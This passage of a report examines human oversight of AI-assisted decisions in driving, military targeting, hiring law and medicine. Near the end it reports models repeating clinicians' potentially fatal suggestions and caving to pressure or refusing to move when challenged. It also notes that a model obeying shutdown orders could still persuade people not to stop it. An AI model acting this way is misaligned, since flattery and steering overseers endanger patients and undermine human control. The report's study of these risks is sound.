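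The car industry's standard, from the engineering body SAE International, divides its six levels into driver support (levels 0 to 2) and automated driving (levels 3 to 5). A level 2 car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the person in the driver's seat is still driving and has to watch the road constantly. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the person must take over when the car signals them to. At level 4, the car can deal with a failure without the person's help, though only in some places or conditions, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could.

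The line between levels 2 and 3 therefore marks whether a person has to watch the road, but it doesn't show that people can. Someone in a level 2 car who hasn't touched the wheel for half an hour is still the driver, although decades of research on the out-of-the-loop problem suggest that they will be slow to notice a failure. If they crash, the classification makes them an obvious person to blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

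### Weapons and target lists

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement in advance, by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long, and against what kinds of target, so a person doesn't have to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, with exceptions for some defences against fast attacks.

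Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if the operator had poor grounds for selecting them. If an officer picks a building from a list that software has compiled and ranked, a missile aimed at it counts as semi-autonomous, however little the officer knows about the building. Software such as Maven, which was used in the Iran campaign, can therefore influence who is killed without counting as an autonomous weapon.

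International talks have concentrated on the weapons too. A group of government experts, established in 2016, meets in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. Its current mandate is to work out, by consensus, elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in 2026. By mid-2025, states had a working draft, known as the rolling text, but no treaty. They agreed that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people can't transfer their legal responsibility to a machine, but they had not agreed on what form any new rules should take.

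Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that decision support had no dedicated multilateral forum at the time. They compare how the two kinds of system cause harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system hurts nobody until a person accepts the output and acts on it. Rules for autonomous weapons therefore mainly limit where, when and against what a weapon can act, while rules for decision support would have to ensure that people can question and reject an output.

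Blanchard and Bruun identify several issues that the talks have neglected or barely touched:

- How far may a commander rely on AI when making a legal judgement, such as whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm? A probability based on past cases may not satisfy a duty to take precautions in this one.
- Do states have to review decision support under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal reviews of new weapons and methods of warfare? The ICRC thinks they do if the software is part of a weapon or influences how people use weapons, but states haven't settled the question.
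- How does using AI early in targeting affect the ability to hold someone accountable later, when investigators need to trace why a person ended up on a list?
- What does human rights law require when these systems depend on mass surveillance and data collection?

They also doubt that the two categories can stay separate. The Patriot missile system, for example, changes category when its crew switches it from manual to automatic mode. Even without a mode change, a support system becomes an autonomous weapon in practice if its operator passively approves everything.

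States could add decision support to the Geneva talks, start a separate process, or deal with it only as part of broader talks on military AI. The Geneva group has experience with human control, but it has mostly avoided rules about particular technologies and might overlook problems specific to AI. A separate process could cover those problems, but it would take more time and might produce contradictory rules. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider a dedicated process but say that any of the three could be justified. If states choose separate processes, the Patriot example is a good reason to coordinate them closely, since otherwise one set of rules would stop applying when a crew changed the system's mode.

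### What the United States and China wrote down

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026; SI is the US administration's term for AI).

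Without a text, neither government can show that the other has broken the agreement. The two phrases also differ, since a person who has ten seconds to approve a target is involved in the decision but may not control it. If the two governments wrote the commitment down, they would have to choose between a requirement that is easy to verify, such as a human order before each strike, and a more meaningful one that is harder to verify.

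### New York City's hiring law

A legal test is easiest to avoid when the company that would have to comply decides whether the test applies. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores, classifies or recommends job candidates if it "substantially" assists or replaces an employer's discretionary decisions. An employer that uses such a tool must get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates.

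The city's rules define substantial assistance narrowly. Employers are covered if they rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions they reached in other ways. An employer that gives the output the same weight as two other factors can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and doesn't have to tell anyone why.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites and job listings of 391 employers. Only 18 employers (about 5%) had published an audit, and 13 (about 3%) had published a notice about the software.

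These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that their use fell outside the definition. The public can't tell these employers apart from those that ignored the law, which is what the title means by "null compliance". The law therefore made its own effectiveness hard to judge.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio compares the rate at which a tool selects one group with the rate for the group it selects most often, and US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had more reason to decide that the law didn't cover them, and the study can't separate these explanations.

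### One hiring tool under four tests

Suppose a company's Paris and New York offices each receive 1,000 applications and have 50 interviews to offer. The company's software scores every applicant from 0 to 100. The written policy gives equal weight to the score, the applicant's experience and a recruiter's rating.

In a careful office, recruiters spend ten minutes on each application and rate it before they see the score. That takes about 167 hours for each city, or more than four weeks of one person's time. In a hurried office, they spend 30 seconds on each, which takes just over eight hours, and they copy the score as their own rating. The score then has two thirds of the weight in practice, although the policy gives it one third. For comparison, the last column shows software that only puts CVs into a standard format.

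| Test | Hurried office | Careful office | Formatting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after the SCHUFA ruling | Probably an automated decision | Probably not | No |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk | Probably exempt |
| New York City's law | The company can argue that it isn't covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The FDA's fourth criterion, if it applied to hiring | Passes if the software explains its scores | Passes if the software explains its scores | No recommendation to check |

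When the recruiters stop reading, the answer clearly changes under only one of the four, the GDPR. Recruiters in the hurried office reject nearly everyone with a low score, much as the bank did in OQ's case. The company would then need an exception under Article 22. If it relied on a contract or consent, rejected applicants could demand human intervention, though this would help little if the same recruiter spent only another 30 seconds on the application.

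Under the AI Act, the scoring software is high-risk in both offices because its purpose is to evaluate job candidates. From December 2027, both offices would have to meet the same requirements, but the hurried one might fail to provide effective oversight.

Under New York's law, a regulator could argue that a copied rating isn't a separate factor, so the score has the most weight. But the regulator would first have to discover that the recruiters were copying, which the company's written policy doesn't reveal. If the company instead openly gave the score 40% of the weight and the other two factors 30% each, the law would apply even if the recruiters read every application carefully.

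The FDA's criterion can't distinguish between the two offices either, because the software and its intended use are the same in both. Choosing whom to interview isn't inherently urgent, so a developer could truthfully say that recruiters have time to review the scores. The time pressure comes from the company's staffing decision, which the developer may never hear about.

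## Design and training that keep the decision with people

The careful recruiters had ten minutes for each application and rated the applicant before they saw the software's score. An organisation can provide that time through staffing and set that order through the design of the screen. Researchers have tested several changes to the screen, mostly in short experiments. There is much less direct evidence for staffing and management measures.

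### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice is a "cognitive forcing function", a design that interrupts quick acceptance so that people think the problem through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose. Someone who has already answered can also compare their answer with the advice, so they are less likely to overlook a disagreement.

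*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient. In one forcing design, people answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. In another they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for it. The comparison designs either showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately or offered no AI.

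| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Forcing also didn't improve overall results. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing, so forcing may have made people reject some good advice too. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first is better than a 30-second wait.

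*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) isolated the effect of answering before seeing the AI's output in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Each checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had to give a provisional diagnosis first. Overall accuracy was 91% for those who saw the output from the start and 90% for those who answered first, while the AI alone scored 94%. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, those who answered first did slightly better when the AI was wrong and slightly worse when it was right.

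The radiologists who answered first revised only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed. Many of the trauma doctors also kept their first answers.

Forcing can also fail to reduce reliance on AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs didn't reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation therefore seems most useful when reviewers have knowledge the machine lacks. If the machine is better at the task, greater independence may preserve the reviewers' mistakes.

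### Keeping the AI's answer independent too

If a doctor gives a language model their diagnosis, the model may just repeat it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model received each case first on its own, then with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis.

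When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models became an average of 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it in their own lists. GPT-4o, an old model, became 29.8 points less likely to include it, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Expert reasoning made the models 20.4 points more likely to include the correct diagnosis, though partly because the expert's list contained it and the models could repeat it.

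The doctor may mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. Software can prevent that by recording its own assessment before it receives the doctor's. If the doctor has to go first in the same conversation, it helps for them to say how sure they are. Lopez and colleagues tested this on three models and found that explicit signs of uncertainty restored the lost accuracy while keeping the benefit of expert input.

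### Evidence for and against several answers

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a larger change called evaluative AI. In his design, the person suggests possible answers, and the software gives evidence for and against each and explains the trade-offs. Ordinary decision support instead recommends an answer and gives reasons for it. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, calls tools like Miller's "pre-conclusive" because they help people reason without reaching the conclusion for them.

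Suppose an official thinks a family is hiding income. An ordinary tool might show a high fraud score and the reasons for it. An evaluative tool would also show the evidence against this, such as a payslip the family sent in voluntarily, and the evidence for a typing error. The official would see the case against the accusation without having to think to look for it.

This design takes longer to use, because people must weigh three explanations instead of approving one, and the software still chooses which evidence to present. Koon's argument for the design is conceptual, and the closest experimental evidence is discouraging. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. Language-model advice helped most when it included a step-by-step explanation. Radiologists were more likely to follow wrong advice when it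 came as a list of possible diagnoses. The experiment shows that offering several answers doesn't automatically make people more critical, though it differed from Miller's design because the AI generated the possibilities and the radiologists didn't choose which ones to test.

A simpler change is to have the AI describe the situation without recommending anything. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts, who chose whether to send medical help or the police to people in mental health crises. Without AI, their choices showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of AI only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. This is good evidence for using descriptions when the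 AI is biased, but people may also ignore flags that are accurate.

### Putting the sources within reach

Sources help only if people open them, which they are more likely to do when it takes little effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's advice. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, along with an AI's verdict, its level of certainty and two documents they could click to open. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. For each claim, participants had five minutes to choose between using the AI's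 verdict and doing more research.

Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and explanations made no significant difference to these rates. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that linked to outside websites, between 10% and 28% of people clicked. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading, since 83% of the group without them opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups.

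Every group could open the documents, so the study can't show how much opening them improved people's decisions. Choosing "Do more research" also carried no penalty, whereas an official who sends a claim back has to deal with it later. Some physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study read the sources and still ended up with a wrong answer.

While preparing their study, Warren and colleagues first asked people whether each claim was true, with no time limit. The first three testers often concentrated on the documents and neglected the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit to make people engage with it. Neglecting the AI was a problem for a study of AI advice, but a benefits office might be pleased if its officials could decide from the documents alone.

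Warnings can direct reviewers' attention to doubtful answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, doctors did better when shown traffic-light ratings and a benchmark score, but the trial can't separate their effects. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that, in experiments with an invented medical task, warnings also reduced the bias people picked up from a faulty AI.

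### What the organisation can do

A good screen can't make up for a 90-second review. Several organisational measures could help, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

| Measure | Purpose | Closest evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on cases per reviewer | Leaves time to check | People reasoned worse under a time limit in Shaw and Nave's experiment | More staff or longer waits |
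| Planted errors with feedback | Keeps reviewers looking for errors and counts how many they catch | Payment and feedback together doubled the rejection of wrong advice in the same research | Time spent on cases that aren't real |
| Regular unaided work | Preserves skill and reveals any decline | Pilots' cognitive skills faded after four months without flying | Slower decisions |
| Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing | Stops approval from being the easy option | People who had to justify their performance made fewer errors in a flight simulation | Writing time |
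| Authority to stop the system | Limits the harm from a fault | Advice only | Backlogs while the system is off |

Planted errors make careful checking worthwhile. A reviewer who handles 20 cases a day with a machine that is wrong 1% of the time will see one real error a week. One planted error a day raises the total to six. Planted errors also give reviewers immediate feedback, which they seldom get on real cases.

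The pilots' experience suggests that one practice day a year would be too little, although none of the studies of skill loss tested a practice schedule. Recorded reasons can also become useless if reviewers paste in a stock phrase or ask a language model to write the reason. Requiring reviewers to name a fact in the file that supports the decision would make this harder and let a colleague check the reason quickly.

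These measures have to continue after the first few months. Zhang and Reicherts found in earlier research that overreliance grew with repeated use of an AI that gave recommendations, even when each use was brief. A one-hour test of a design can therefore miss overreliance that develops later.

### CSET's advice to military commanders

The most detailed organisational advice for armed forces comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), Probasco, Toner and colleagues make five recommendations:

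- Commanders should decide when, where and for what a system may be used, and be able to withdraw it when conditions change.
- Operators should train on the system, with examinations and formal qualifications for those involved in lethal decisions.
- Units should be assessed frequently or continuously, using records of how well the system works.
- Each unit should have a responsible AI officer, similar to a weapons safety officer.
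- The military should keep a central, searchable record of AI failures and harms, and publish some of the reports.

The Navy's Close-In Weapon System is a precedent for restricting use. It can fire autonomously, but crews allow this only under strict conditions. CSET also warns against moving a tool from one user to another. A trained intelligence officer might spot a mistake in a language model's summary that a senior commander without that training would miss.

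These recommendations have not been tested. The one on training needs particular care, because the doctors in Pakistan who had AI training still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. Asking operators to explain automation bias in an examination would therefore prove little. Examiners should give them wrong outputs and count how many they catch.

The staffing that human judgement requires is harder to protect. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report that 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. They want the military to use such systems for more tasks, but warn that leaders may then underestimate how many people and how much time judgement still requires. They also expect some users to check less, assuming the software has already cross-checked everything, as some staff reportedly assumed about Maven before the strike on Minab.

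### Rules for the models themselves

Developers also write rules for how their models should treat people's choices. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) bases its guidance on five values, including human agency. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent. Within OpenAI's limits and subject to human oversight, models should serve what people value, and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what that is.

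A model can face a difficult judgement when someone asks what to write to their partner. Some people want a quick draft, while others have stopped making such decisions themselves. Doing what they ask respects their choice, but could weaken the second group's ability to choose for themselves.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). The draft would require models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. These rules would matter most for agents that act alone. They would help less when an official is reading a model's recommendation, because a model that obeys every order to stop can still persuade people that they don't need to stop it.

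Microsoft hadn't used the draft code in training when it published it, so how its models behaved then can't show whether the code works. Tests of older models suggest that good instructions aren't enough. Lopez and colleagues told models to analyse each case themselves, yet on average the models repeated 32% of the clinician's suggestions that experts had rated as potentially fatal. Running each case 20 times and keeping only suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs cut this to 5%. When clinicians argued with the models, some models gave in easily, which would let a doctor's mistake stand, and others refused to move, which would put pressure on a doctor who was right.

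### Redesigning the benefits office

The made-up benefits office could combine these measures. Its six officials have 90 seconds for each of the 1,200 claims flagged a day, but a proper decision takes 15 minutes.

In the new design, the software identifies a specific mismatch instead of showing a fraud score. For example, it might find an income of €1,900 on the form and €2,300 in the employer's record. It then writes to the family to ask about the mismatch, and payments continue in the meantime. Suppose these letters settle 800 of the 1,200 claims. The other 400, including those from families who didn't reply, go to an official. The office doesn't treat silence as evidence of fraud.

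The official sees the documents side by side on one screen, with evidence for and against three explanations: a clerical error, a change the family hasn't reported yet, and a deliberate false statement. They can add their own explanation. They then record a provisional decision to approve or refuse the claim, along with the fact that best supports it.

The software fixes its own assessment before the official answers but shows it only afterward. If the two assessments differ, a second official decides without seeing either. The veterinary radiologists' reluctance to revise their answers suggests that showing the advice late and relying on the first official to reconsider wouldn't be enough.

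The office also plants errors and has experienced staff recheck a random sample of claims, including ones the letters settled and ones the software never flagged. If one claim in ten leads to a disagreement, the daily work looks like this:

| Task | Cases | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decisions | 400 | 15 | 6,000 |
| Planted errors | 20 | 15 | 300 |
| Disagreements | 40 | 15 | 600 |
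| Rechecks | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| Total | | | 7,500 |

This takes 25 officials working 300 minutes a day each, and the office has only 6. Recruiting and training another 19 would cost €380,000, at €20,000 each, plus their salaries. The office would still need far fewer people than the 60 required to decide every claim by hand. No official handles more than 20 cases a day, and any extra cases wait while payments continue.

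Each official gets one case a day without the software's evidence, to stay in practice. Any official can suspend a type of flag that looks faulty, and only a manager who has examined the problem can restore it. With the software off completely, 25 officials could decide 500 claims a day, compared with 120 for the original six.

The planted errors show what share of mistakes officials catch. After 20 working days there would be 400 planted errors, and if officials caught 320, their true catch rate would probably be between 76% and 84%. The rechecks show how often officials and the software wrongly refuse or approve claims, and whether some groups of families fare worse. The plain files show whether officials' unaided accuracy is falling.

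None of this proves that the software's assessment helps. To test whether it does, the office could hide the assessment for a random half of the claims and compare the rechecked decisions in that half with those in the other half. If officials decide just as well without the assessment, the office can remove it and keep the evidence screen.
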